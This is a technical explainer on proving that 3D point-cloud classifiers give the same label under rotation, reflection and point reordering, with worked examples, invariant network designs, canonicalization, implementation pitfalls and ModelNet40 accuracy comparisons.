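# Certifying that 3D object classifiers are invariant to rotation, reflection and reordering under adversarial inputs

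## 3D objects, their symmetries and what a certificate claims

A 3D object classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a digital description of an object's shape and returns a category such as chair, lamp or airplane. Self-driving cars, robot arms and augmented-reality headsets use such programs to interpret measurements from their depth sensors. A chair is still a chair when someone turns it or when a file lists its measured points in a different order, so the classifier should return the same category. But turning the chair or shuffling its points changes nearly every number the network receives, and an ordinary network may well return a different category.

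An adversarial input is one chosen to make a classifier fail. An adversary who may rotate an object freely and reorder its points has an enormous number of versions to pick from, so testing a few of them is weak protection against a search for the worst one. Certification means trying to prove, for a given object, that no version in a stated set changes the predicted category.

### Point clouds and ModelNet40

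A point cloud represents an object as N points in space, usually on its surface. It is stored as an N-by-3 matrix X, with one row per point and columns for the x, y and z coordinates. The order of the rows is arbitrary. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) presented an early neural network that works directly on these points and allows further columns, such as colour or the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point).

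Many experiments in this field use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It is part of ModelNet, a larger collection introduced in *3D ShapeNets* (2014) that holds 151,128 models in 660 categories. The models come largely from model-sharing websites. Crowd workers removed mislabelled models, and the researchers then removed stray items by hand, such as a floor or a person standing next to the object.

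The original files describe surfaces, so each research group makes its own point clouds from them. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object, in proportion to area, and normalized the result to fit a sphere of radius 1. This kind of preparation removes differences in position and size before the points reach the network, but not differences in rotation, reflection or order. Because of this normalization, *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) leaves shifts and changes of scale out of its certificates.

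The pose of the objects differs between versions of ModelNet40. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (2018) describes objects that stand upright but face arbitrary directions. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) points out that most recent work uses a version whose objects are also aligned with one another. Accuracy on ModelNet40 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers used and how they rotated the objects.

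### Rotations, reflections and reorderings

A rotation about the origin is a 3-by-3 matrix R that preserves lengths and angles (RᵀR = I) and has determinant 1. The nine entries of R satisfy six independent equations, which leaves three free parameters, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle. The rotations form the rotation group SO(3). Dropping the determinant condition adds the matrices with determinant −1, which combine a rotation with a mirror reflection, and gives the orthogonal group O(3). A permutation reorders the rows of X and can be written as a matrix P with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. Rotating every point in the cloud by R and reordering the rows by P turns X into PXRᵀ.

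In mathematics, a group of transformations is a set in which applying any two in succession gives another transformation in the set, and every transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The orbit of a point cloud X under a group is the set of all versions of X that the group can produce. Two point clouds either have the same orbit or have no version in common.

A function f is invariant under a group if f(gX) = f(X) for every transformation g in the group, and equivariant if f(gX) = g f(X), so that the output transforms with the input. *Structure-based drug design with geometric deep learning* (2022) uses a molecule's formation energy, a number that doesn't depend on the molecule's orientation, as an example of invariance, and its dipole, a vector that rotates with the molecule, as an example of equivariance. An object's category label should be invariant.

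Four points are enough to see all of this at work. Take a corner with three perpendicular arms of lengths 1, 2 and 3.

| Row | X | X after a quarter turn about the z axis | The turned cloud with rows 2 and 3 swapped | X mirrored (x becomes −x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
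| 4 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

The sorted list of the six distances between points is 1, 2, √5, 3, √10, √13 in every column, so it is invariant under rotation, reflection and reordering. The quarter turn moves the average of the four points from (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) to (−0.5, 0.25, 0.75). Rotating the original average directly gives the same result, so the average is equivariant under rotation. The determinant of the three arms, taken from shortest to longest, is 6 in the first three columns and −6 in the last, so it is invariant under rotation and reordering but changes sign under reflection. Since no rotation or reordering can turn 6 into −6, the mirrored cloud lies outside the orbit of X under rotations and reorderings.

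The largest z coordinate is not invariant under all rotations. It equals 3 in all four columns and would seem invariant to someone who only turned objects about the vertical axis, but a quarter turn about the x axis reduces it to 2.

These four points have 4! = 24 orderings, few enough to check one by one. A cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024!, or about 10^2640, and a machine that had tested 10^18 orderings per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Rotations form a continuum, so no finite list can include them all either, and invariance over a whole orbit has to be proved.

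When the input has columns beyond the coordinates, a rotation R must be applied to the normals as well, because they are directions, while colours stay unchanged. A permutation must move each row as a whole. Rotating the coordinates but not the normals produces an input outside the orbit, because the normals no longer match the surface. Software often computes normals from the order in which a mesh lists each triangle's corners, so if the mesh is reflected and that order is kept, all the recomputed normals point to the wrong side of the surface.

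### Choosing the symmetry

A guarantee over an orbit is useful only if the true label is the same throughout that orbit, which the certificate itself cannot establish. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) list as a limitation of their own guarantees that whoever issues one must know beforehand that the task has the symmetry. In practice, this means checking whether each transformation preserves the true label.

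Whether a classifier should be invariant to reflection depends on its categories. The mirror image of a left shoe is a right shoe, so if those are separate categories, reflection changes the label and the symmetry group should be SO(3), which contains only rotations. If the categories are "shoe" and "boot", reflection doesn't change the label, and O(3), which also includes reflections, is a reasonable choice. O(3) seems harmless for the ModelNet40 categories too, since a mirrored guitar, for example, is still a guitar.

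The mistake matters most in chemistry. Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025), in *Chi-Geometry*, define an object as chiral if no combination of rotations and shifts carries it onto its mirror image. The four-point corner is chiral, and so are many drug molecules. The two mirror forms of a drug can bind very differently to the same protein, as Adams and Pattanaik (2021) stress in *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations*. A network whose only inputs are a molecule's distances and angles cannot tell the forms apart, because reflection preserves both, as *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) explains. Weaver and Lupo Pasini tested this on artificial molecules with random atom types and positions, and two reflection-invariant networks did no better than chance at telling one form from the other.

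In an earlier benchmark, one of these networks, DimeNet++, reached 65.7% accuracy on the same kind of question. Since its inputs are identical for two mirror images, Weaver and Lupo Pasini attribute the accuracy above 50% to extraneous correlations in the benchmark's molecules. An accuracy figure can therefore suggest an ability that the network's construction rules out. Conversely, a plain network without reflection invariance also performed at chance level, although it could in principle have learned the distinction.

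*Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a network that is invariant only to rotations and shifts. Such a network needs a quantity that changes sign under reflection, like the determinant above or the "directed distance" in *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (2024).

Rotation can also be the wrong symmetry. The standard example is the handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. In three dimensions, labels depend on which way is up when a robot must tell a standing bottle from a fallen one, or when a system reads arrow-shaped signs. Rotations about the vertical axis may still leave the labels unchanged in such tasks, and if they do, they are the group to choose.

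Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, derived a lower bound on a classifier's error when its symmetry doesn't match the labels. They call a model's symmetry correct at an input if the transformed input occurs in the data with the label the symmetry requires, incorrect if it occurs with a different label, and extrinsic if it never occurs. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its error is lowest when it picks the most probable label in each orbit. The total probability of the other labels, summed over all orbits, is the lower bound. Their worked example has four possible inputs in two orbits. One orbit has a single label and adds nothing to the bound. The other contains two inputs with different labels and probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so every invariant classifier errs at least 30% of the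 time, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of training data. By the same reasoning, a reflection-invariant classifier errs at least half the time when distinguishing left shoes from right shoes in equal numbers.

The extrinsic case is the common one on ModelNet40. An upside-down bathtub is still a bathtub, but the dataset contains no upside-down ones. Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish original ModelNet40 objects from randomly rotated ones, and it was right about 94% of the time. If the objects had no preferred orientation, it would have been right 50% of the time. Orientation is also somewhat predictive of category. Using only a rough estimate of an object's orientation, they could identify its category in 12.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. An invariant classifier cannot use this information. In their experiments, a network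 trained on the original objects reached 78.1% accuracy on the original test set, and the same design trained on randomly rotated objects reached 62.0%.

This counts against invariance only where objects arrive in the orientation of the training data. The network that scored 78.1% fell to 16.9% when the testers rotated the test objects, and an adversary would certainly rotate them.

### Three claims about a label

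People use "rotation-invariant" and "certified" to describe quite different guarantees. Three claims cover nearly all of them. In each, f is the classifier and X is a given point cloud.

- Claim A: the label is the same over the whole orbit. f(PXRᵀ) = f(X) for every permutation P and every rotation R.
- Claim B: the label is the same over a range of transformations. For example, f(XRᵀ) = f(X) for every rotation R about the vertical axis by at most 5 degrees.
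- Claim C: the label is the same over the whole orbit and for any bounded displacement of the points. f(P(X + D)Rᵀ) = f(X) for every P, every R and every N-by-3 matrix D of displacements whose size is at most ε.

Depending on the task, R may instead range over O(3) or over rotations about one axis. The size of D is normally its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an object of radius 1 with 1,024 points and ε = 0.1, an adversary could move one point by 0.1 or every point by about 0.003.

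Claim C with ε = 0 is claim A. Claim A implies claim B for any range of rotations, but not for other deformations such as twisting or tapering, because these take an object out of its orbit. A certificate for rotations of up to 5 degrees implies nothing about a rotation of 6 degrees. What can be certified also depends on the axis. Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way about the vertical axis, but only 58.7% for rotations of up to 5 degrees about all three axes together. Both figures come from a random subset of 100 test objects, with 64 points each.

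The four-point corner shows why claim C can't be obtained more simply by certifying a displacement large enough to cover rotation. Measured row by row, X is √10, or about 3.2, from its turned copy and 2 from its mirror image. Any bound large enough to include the turned copy, which is the same object, also includes the mirror image, which may be a different one. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore treat the transformation and the displacement separately and bound only the displacement.

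All three claims concern a single point cloud. Claim A can also be made for every possible input, in which case it states that f is invariant. The other two claims become too strong if they are made for every input. If no input changed its label under a turn of up to 5 degrees about the vertical, the guarantee could be applied repeatedly, and 72 steps of 5 degrees would cover a full circle, so the classifier would be invariant under every turn about that axis. Claim C would imply even more. A series of small displacements can change any point cloud into any other with the same number of points, such as a chair into a lamp, so if no small displacement ever changed a label, all of these objects would have the same label. A useful classifier must have boundaries between its categories, and objects near a boundary cannot have a certificate against displacement. Certificates for these two claims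 are therefore issued for one object at a time.

Researchers summarize results on a test set with certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. Lorenz and colleagues instead report the share of correctly classified inputs that are certified. In one of their experiments, which allowed every coordinate of 64 points to move by up to 0.01, a network trained for provable robustness classified 77.6% of the test objects correctly and had certificates for 91.4% of those, so its certified accuracy was roughly 71%. The same design with ordinary training classified 85.7% correctly but had no certificates. Certified accuracy describes only the test set, and each new object needs its own certificate.

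### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof from the network's construction is the only evidence that covers every input at once. If each step is invariant or equivariant in the right way, claim A holds for the whole network. PointNet, for instance, takes a maximum over the points, which does not depend on their order. But the proof applies to the design in exact arithmetic, while real programs round and contain steps that the proof may leave out. If the loading code keeps only the first 1,024 of 2,048 rows, the complete system depends on the order of the points even if the network is invariant.

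Random testing only estimates how often rotation changes a classifier's label. If 1,000 random rotations of an object all leave its label unchanged, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of rotations change it. That may be good enough for an object that turns at random, but an adversary needs only one rotation that changes the label. An average over many objects gives even less information about each one, and some objects provide no useful test of invariance. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) measured almost no effect of rotation on the internal representations of invariant designs, and reported accuracy alongside. It left out bottles, vases and cones because a turn about the vertical barely alters them.

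An attack searches for a transformation that changes the label. Finding one refutes the claim for that object, but an attack may fail either because the classifier is robust or because the search was poor. Lorenz and colleagues note that failed attacks have often misled people in image recognition, where stronger attacks broke most of the defences that had withstood earlier ones.

A deterministic certificate is a computed proof for one object. The method of Lorenz and colleagues takes a range of rotations and encloses all the resulting versions of the object in a region that is simple to describe. It then bounds the network's outputs over that region and checks that the correct label scores highest throughout. The method never certifies an object whose label can change within the range. But the region also contains point clouds that no rotation would produce, so the method fails to certify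 some objects whose label cannot change, and a missing certificate does not show that the classifier is vulnerable.

A probabilistic certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes the majority label. Smoothing works for almost any network, but the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the underlying network, so anyone relying on it must also deploy the vote, which requires extra computation. Because the vote uses a random sample of copies, the certificate may be wrong with a small probability that the user sets. If that probability is 0.1% per object, certifying the 2,468 test objects of ModelNet40 could produce two or three false certificates on average.

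This evidence is of little use without the classifier's accuracy, because a program that labels every object a chair is also invariant. It satisfies claims A, B and C for every input and any ε and passes every random test, and no attack can change its output, but its certified accuracy is only the share of chairs in the test set.

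## Building a classifier whose invariance can be proved

A network satisfies claim A for every input if it applies an equivariant stage h and then an invariant stage k. For any transformation g, k(h(gX)) = k(g h(X)) = k(h(X)), where the first equality holds because h is equivariant and the second because k is invariant. Any layers may follow k, because they receive identical numbers for every transformed version of the object. The hard part is finding equivariant and invariant layers that keep enough information about the shape to recognize it.

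### Order

Suppose a network applies one function φ to each row of X, adds the results and passes the sum to a second function ρ. Two lines prove that the order of the rows doesn't matter, where π(i) is the row that P moves to position i:

F(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_N))

F(PX) = ρ(φ(x_π(1)) + φ(x_π(2)) + … + φ(x_π(N))) = F(X)

The second line has the same terms as the first in a different order, so the sum is the same. The proof also works with a maximum in place of the sum. Deep Sets uses the sum and PointNet uses the maximum, and *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) names both networks as prominent examples of built-in invariance. The proof holds for any φ and ρ, so the network is invariant however it is trained.

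Since φ processes one point at a time, many later networks add layers in which points exchange information. In a graph layer, each point i receives messages from a set of neighbours N(i) and combines them, for example by taking their maximum. If the coordinates alone determine N(i), reordering the cloud only reorders the layer's output rows, so the layer is equivariant. A final pooling over all points then makes the network invariant. For example, the classifiers in *LexiCan* (2026) link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and finally join the mean and the maximum over all points.

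Attention layers, in which every point takes a weighted average over all the points, work the same way. The layer computes three matrices Q, K and V row by row from the input and returns AV, where A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), d is the number of columns of K, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. Reordering the input by a permutation matrix P replaces Q, K and V by PQ, PK and PV. A then becomes PAPᵀ, and the output becomes PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order. The argument fails if the network also receives each point's row number, as language models receive each word's position.

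### Inner products survive rotation

Nothing so far handles rotation, because φ still receives raw coordinates. Most of the remedies use one fact, which can be shown with the three points a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 0) and c = (1, 1, 1). A 90-degree rotation about the z axis sends each point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 1) |
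| a·a, b·b, c·c | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 4, 3 |
| a·b | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| a·c | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| b·c | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |

Every coordinate triple has changed, but the matrix of inner products XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix, has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 3) both before and after. In general, (XRᵀ)(XRᵀ)ᵀ = XRᵀRXᵀ = XXᵀ, because RᵀR = I. Distances and angles are also unchanged, since |a − b|² = a·a − 2a·b + b·b and the cosine of an angle is an inner product divided by the product of two lengths.

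The Gram matrix depends on the order of the points. Swapping a and b swaps its first two rows and its first two columns, so a network that takes the matrix as input still needs pooling to be invariant to order. The matrix also has more than a million entries for 1,024 points, so practical designs instead compute a small set of invariants around each point.

### Distances, angles and local axes

*Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) introduced RIConv, a layer that replaces each neighbour's coordinates with four numbers. It picks a reference point p, finds its nearest neighbours and computes their centroid m. For each neighbour x, it records the distances from x to p and m, and two angles relative to the line from p to m. Rotating the cloud rotates p, m and x together, so none of the four numbers changes. The layer then cuts the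 neighbourhood into slices along the line from p to m, takes the maximum within each slice and applies a convolution to the sequence of slices. This step is also invariant, because a point's slice depends on its position along a line that turns with the object.

The line from p to m has no direction when the two points coincide, so RIConv then uses the neighbour farthest from p instead of m. When p and m are close, a small movement of m can change the line's direction sharply. *RIConv++* (Zhang, Hua and Yeung, 2022) therefore replaces the line with a local reference axis, which is close to the surface normal on a nearly flat patch. The axis is the eigenvector v with the smallest eigenvalue λ of Σ, the sum of w_i(x_i − p)(x_i − p)ᵀ over the neighbours x_i. The weights w_i depend only on distance from p, so a rotation R changes Σ to RΣRᵀ. Since Σv = λv implies (RΣRᵀ)(Rv) = λRv, the axis rotates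 with the object and its angles to other directions in the object stay the same.

That proof still has a gap, because a solver may return either v or −v as the eigenvector. Replacing v with −v changes an angle of 70 degrees with the axis to 110 degrees. The proof therefore needs a rule for choosing the sign so that the chosen vector rotates with the object. For instance, v could be chosen to point to the same side as the weighted sum of the neighbours, but this rule is undefined when that sum is perpendicular to v.

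RIConv++ uses eight numbers per neighbour, four relating the neighbour to p and four relating it to the next neighbour clockwise around the axis. *RISurConv* (Zhang, Yang and Xiang, 2024) uses fourteen: one distance, five angles describing two triangles that share the edge from p to the neighbour, and eight angles between edges and surface normals. Removing those last eight angles lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 from 96.0% to 88.2%.

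Local designs share the drawback of describing each neighbourhood separately. *Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024) points out that methods based on local axes often lose the relative orientation of patches. RIConv++ counters this by widening the neighbourhoods from 8 points in the first layer to 128 in the fifth.

### Vector features

The second design keeps directions inside the network and removes them only at the end. *Vector Neurons* (Deng, Litany and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single number that an ordinary network uses for each feature with a vector in space. A point with C features therefore carries a C-by-3 matrix V, and rotating the object by R turns V into VRᵀ.

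A linear layer multiplies V from the left by a weight matrix W, and a rotation multiplies it from the right by Rᵀ. Since W(VRᵀ) = (WV)Rᵀ, the layer is equivariant for any W. The layer cannot include the usual constant offset, because the offset would not rotate with the object.

The usual nonlinearity, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so its effect on coordinates depends on the choice of axes. Vector Neurons instead use linear layers to compute two vectors from V, a feature q and a direction k. If q·k ≥ 0, the output is q. Otherwise, the output is q minus its component along k. Rotation leaves q·k unchanged, so the same case applies before and after, and in either case the output rotates with q and k.

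If q = (1, −1, 0) and k = (0, 2, 0), their inner product is −2, and removing the component of q along k leaves (1, 0, 0). After a quarter turn about z, q is (1, 1, 0) and k is (−2, 0, 0). The inner product is still −2, and the output is (0, 1, 0), the old output after the same quarter turn. Ordinary ReLU would map the original q to (1, 0, 0) but leave the turned q at (1, 1, 0), and no quarter turn relates those two outputs.

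Pooling over points is similar. For each feature, the network gives every point a score, the inner product of its vector with a learned direction computed from the same point, and keeps the vector with the highest score. The scores are invariant, so the network selects the same point after any rotation. Batch normalization, which rescales features using averages over many objects, acts only on the lengths of the vectors, because averaging the vectors themselves would mix objects in unrelated poses. *VN-Transformer* (2022) showed that attention can also be equivariant, because weights computed from inner products are invariant and an average of vectors with invariant weights is equivariant.

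At the end, the network multiplies one equivariant matrix by the transpose of another: (VRᵀ)(TRᵀ)ᵀ = VRᵀRTᵀ = VTᵀ. Setting T = V gives the Gram matrix of the features, with C² entries. Deng and colleagues instead compute a T with only three rows, which acts as a learned coordinate system and gives 3C numbers. For C = 300, that is 900 numbers rather than 90,000. Keeping only the length of each vector would reduce the output to C numbers but lose the angles between features. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) uses such lengths in a graph network.

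### One standard pose

Canonicalization changes the input without changing the network. If y maps every member of an orbit to the same member of that orbit, then f(y(X)) is invariant for any f, even a network trained without rotated objects. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) gives this definition and treats averaging over poses, discussed below, as its generalization.

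The usual standard pose comes from the principal axes, the directions in which the points spread out most and least. For a cloud centred at the origin, these are the eigenvectors of S = XᵀX, a 3-by-3 matrix that does not depend on the order of the rows. The columns of E are the unit eigenvectors, sorted by eigenvalue. A rotation R turns X into XRᵀ, S into RSRᵀ and E into RE, so the cloud's coordinates along its own axes remain XE, because (XRᵀ)(RE) = XE.

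As with the local axis, each column of E can have either sign. This gives eight possible matrices, four rotations and four that include a reflection. *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) notes that standard solvers return only one of the four rotations, and the one they return can change when the object turns. A network that uses the solver's output directly is therefore not invariant, even though the equation above appears to prove that it is.

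There are two exact repairs. The first picks the signs from the shape itself. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) scores the cloud's asymmetry along each axis, uses the scores to choose the signs, and proves that the resulting pose is the same after any rotation or shift. This rule works only if the shape has some asymmetry to measure. The second repair runs the network on all four poses and pools the outputs. Changing the solver's signs only permutes the poses, so a sum or maximum over the outputs is invariant, by the same argument as for reordering points.

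Sorting by eigenvalue fixes the order of the axes. When two eigenvalues are too close to order reliably, a designer can allow every order, which gives 6 orders times 8 sign choices, or 48 matrices. Half of them are rotations, so the network must pool over 24 poses. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, as for a round table, any pair of perpendicular directions in the tabletop can be the axes, so 24 poses do not cover every case. Dym and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing a standard pose avoids abrupt changes.

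Sorting the rows by x, then by y where x is equal, then by z, gives them a standard order too. The sorting has to come after the choice of pose, because rotation can change which row has the smallest x.

### Averaging over a set of rotations

Let G be a finite group of rotations, and let F(X) be the average of f(Xgᵀ) over all g in G. If the input is rotated by some h in G, the output is the average of f(Xhᵀgᵀ) = f(X(gh)ᵀ) over all g in G. As g runs through G, gh does too, so the average is unchanged. The proof requires h to be in G, so it does not establish invariance to other rotations.

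The average can change under a rotation outside G. For example, let G be the four quarter turns about the vertical axis, let the cloud be the single point (1, 0, 0), and let f return the absolute value of the x coordinate. The four rotated versions give 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the point is first turned 45 degrees about the same axis, all four give about 0.71. A larger group narrows the gaps between rotations but cannot close them, because the largest finite rotation group that isn't tied to a single main axis has only 60 members, the rotations of an icosahedron. Averaging over all of SO(3) would give exact invariance, but that average is an integral, and a program that estimates it from random rotations is only approximately invariant.

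Pooling over a finite group gives exact invariance to every rotation if each shape is first aligned to its principal axes. *Deep Positional and Relational Feature Learning for Rotation-Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) does this with 120 poses. Alignment removes the arbitrary rotation but leaves the signs of the axes ambiguous, and pooling over the group removes that ambiguity. Four poses would have been enough for the proof. The paper uses more because principal axes can align two chairs differently, and extra poses raise the chance that some of them match.

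### Mirror images

The algebra of Vector Neurons relies on RᵀR = I but not on det R = 1. Reflections also satisfy RᵀR = I, so the network, though described as SO(3)-equivariant, is equivariant under all of O(3), and after its final inner products it gives an object and its mirror image the same label. RIConv and any other network that uses only distances and unsigned angles also give mirror images the same label. RISurConv does too, according to its published formulas, which choose adjacent neighbours by distance and use only unsigned angles.

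RIConv++ can distinguish mirror images because it orders neighbours clockwise. Reflection reverses this order, so each neighbour is paired with the one on its other side and the features can change. Pooling over the four right-handed principal-axis poses also distinguishes mirror images, provided the network f does. Pooling over all eight sign choices gives mirror images the same output. So does pooling over the set of 120 poses, because that set contains each pose's reflection through the origin.

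If the task requires telling an object from its mirror image, a signed volume can do so, as the determinant did for the four-point corner. Reflecting a, b and c leaves their Gram matrix unchanged but changes their determinant from 2 to −2. Swapping a and b also changes the sign, so the three vectors must not depend on the order of the rows. In a Vector Neuron network, three features pooled over all points meet this condition, and the final layers can take their determinant as an additional input. If an object has a plane of mirror symmetry, all three vectors lie in that plane and the determinant is 0, which is correct because the object and its reflection are the same.

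### Where code departs from the proof

Programs depart from the proofs above in a few recurring places.

| Step in the program | What fails in the proof | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest-point sampling starts at the first row or a random row | The sampled points depend on row order or chance | Start at the point farthest from the centroid |
| A neighbour list keeps the first K points found within a radius | N(i) depends on row order, so the graph layer is not equivariant | Keep the K nearest points, or all points in the radius |
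| Two points tie for the last place among the nearest neighbours | The program breaks the tie by row number | Keep all tied points, or make no claim for that input |
| A voxel or spherical grid has a fixed position in space | Points change cells as the object turns, so features change | Place the grid in a standard pose, or claim only the grid's own symmetries |
| A solver returns an eigenvector with arbitrary sign | The axes rotate with the object only up to sign | Fix signs by a rule, or pool over all sign choices |
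| Arithmetic is rounded | RᵀR = I and reordered sums hold only approximately | Bound the error and require a larger gap between the top two scores |

Farthest-point sampling deserves the most attention, because RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv all use it to choose their reference points. It starts at one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. For four points on a line at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6, a sample of two that starts at 0 is {0, 6}, and one that starts at 1 is {1, 6}. The starting point can therefore change which points the later layers receive, even if those layers are invariant. With a random start, the program may even give two answers for the same file. Starting at the point farthest from the centroid makes the sample depend only on the object's shape, except when distances tie. Ties are common in symmetric objects sampled on a regular pattern, and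 an adversary can create them.

Fixed grids can lower accuracy on rotated objects. In figures that Zhang and colleagues collected for their RIConv++ paper, one spherical design scored 91.4% on upright ModelNet40 objects and 84.8% on freely rotated ones. They attribute the drop to the design's discretized sphere. RIConv's slices avoid this problem because they lie along a line that turns with the object.

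Rounding alone is usually harmless. Reordering a list of numbers leaves their maximum exactly the same and changes only the last digits of their floating-point sum. Some numerical safeguards also leave the proof intact. For example, the code for Vector Neurons avoids division by zero by dividing k by its length plus a small constant, and that length is invariant. Rounding causes trouble when a tiny error changes a discrete choice, such as which neighbour is nearest or which sign an axis takes, because everything computed afterwards may then differ by a large amount. A bound on rounding error must therefore cover those choices as well as the final scores.

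Fixing the code would not make a learned alignment step exact. PointNet includes a small network that predicts a transformation to apply to the point cloud. Deng and colleagues say this achieves only approximate pose invariance and needs extensive training on rotated data.

### Cost and accuracy

Canonicalization adds the least computation, since it needs only one 3-by-3 eigenvalue problem per object and one run of an existing network. Pooling over poses multiplies the running time by 4, 24 or 120. Zhang and colleagues timed several networks on one machine, using batches of 16 objects. PointNet++, a successor of PointNet, took 0.129 seconds, so 24 poses would take about 3 seconds and 120 poses more than 15. Networks built on local invariants can be faster than an ordinary one. RIConv took 0.092 seconds, RISurConv 0.049 and RIConv++ 0.029. RIConv++ also has just 0.42 million trainable parameters,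 compared with 14 million for RISurConv. Vector Neurons store three numbers for every feature and need special versions of most layers.

*Recent progress in rotation-invariant point cloud networks* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest recent collection of accuracy results. The ModelNet40 figures in the table below come from that paper, except those for RIConv++ and Point Transformer v2, which come from the RISurConv paper. "Upright" means rotated only about the vertical axis.

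| Network | Source of invariance | Trained upright, tested upright | Trained upright, tested in any rotation | Trained and tested in any rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISurConv | distances, angles, normals | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| GLC-HCAN | local geometry | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| RIConv++ | distances, angles, local axes | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| VN-DGCNN | vector features | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
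| RIConv | distances, angles | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| E2PN | finite set of rotations | 90.5% | 44.4% | 88.6% |
| SPE-Net | training | 92.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Point Transformer v2 | none | 94.2% | 51.8% | 88.3% |

The first two columns are the relevant comparison for a claim of invariance. Both involve training on upright objects, so if the same trained network is used in both tests, exact invariance means the two figures must be equal. The third column involves a new training run and may differ for that reason alone, as it does for VN-DGCNN, the Vector Neuron version of a graph network. E2PN's figures show how well exact invariance to a finite set of rotations holds up under arbitrary ones. RIConv's difference of 0.1 points amounts to two or three of the 2,468 test objects, which is small but more than its proof allows. Sampling or ties could cause a difference like this. Equal figures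 are consistent with invariance but don't prove it, because rotation can change which objects are classified correctly without changing how many.

RISurConv's 95.6% accuracy is 3.1 points above the next invariant network in the table and also exceeds Point Transformer v2's accuracy on upright objects. The figure is self-reported and sensitive to the design, since accuracy fell to 91.9% with three triangles per neighbour instead of two. A safer estimate for provably invariant designs on this dataset is 91% to 92.5%, roughly two to three points below the best ordinary network on upright objects.

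Accuracy figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. For PointNet trained on upright objects and tested on objects in any rotation, the RIConv paper lists 12.8% and the RIConv++ paper 21.6%. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) takes its PointNet and Vector Neuron baseline figures from earlier publications. The 2026 benchmark *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* reports 91.3% for a trained RIConv, almost five points above the original figure, and the same 91.3% for objects rotated at its 120-degree setting. A design's accuracy evidently varies with the training and the choice of objects, but its invariance held to within a few objects in both studies.

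## Where invariant representations merge different shapes or change abruptly

An invariance proof shows only that the network gives the same output for an object and its transformed versions. It doesn't limit how the network treats two different shapes, or how quickly the output changes when the points move slightly. A network can therefore satisfy claim A for every input and still give a chair and a stool identical features, or give very different features to two almost identical scans of the same table.

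### Different shapes with the same distances

The sorted list of all distances between points is invariant under rotation, reflection and reordering, but it does not determine the shape. For example, the sets {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17} on a line have the same 15 distances, which are the whole numbers from 1 to 13, plus 16 and 17. The gaps between neighbouring points are 1, 3, 6, 2, 5 in the first set and 1, 7, 3, 2, 4 in the second. Shifting a set preserves its gaps and flipping it reverses their order, so the two sets are different shapes.

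The same happens with solid objects. A pyramid with a triangular base, base edges of 3 and slanted edges of 4 has the same six distances between its corners as one with base edges of 4 and slanted edges of 3, though the first is almost twice as tall. A classifier that receives only the list of distances must give both pyramids the same label. Grouping the distances by corner distinguishes the pyramids, because the tip of the tall one has distances 4, 4, 4 and no corner of the flat one does.

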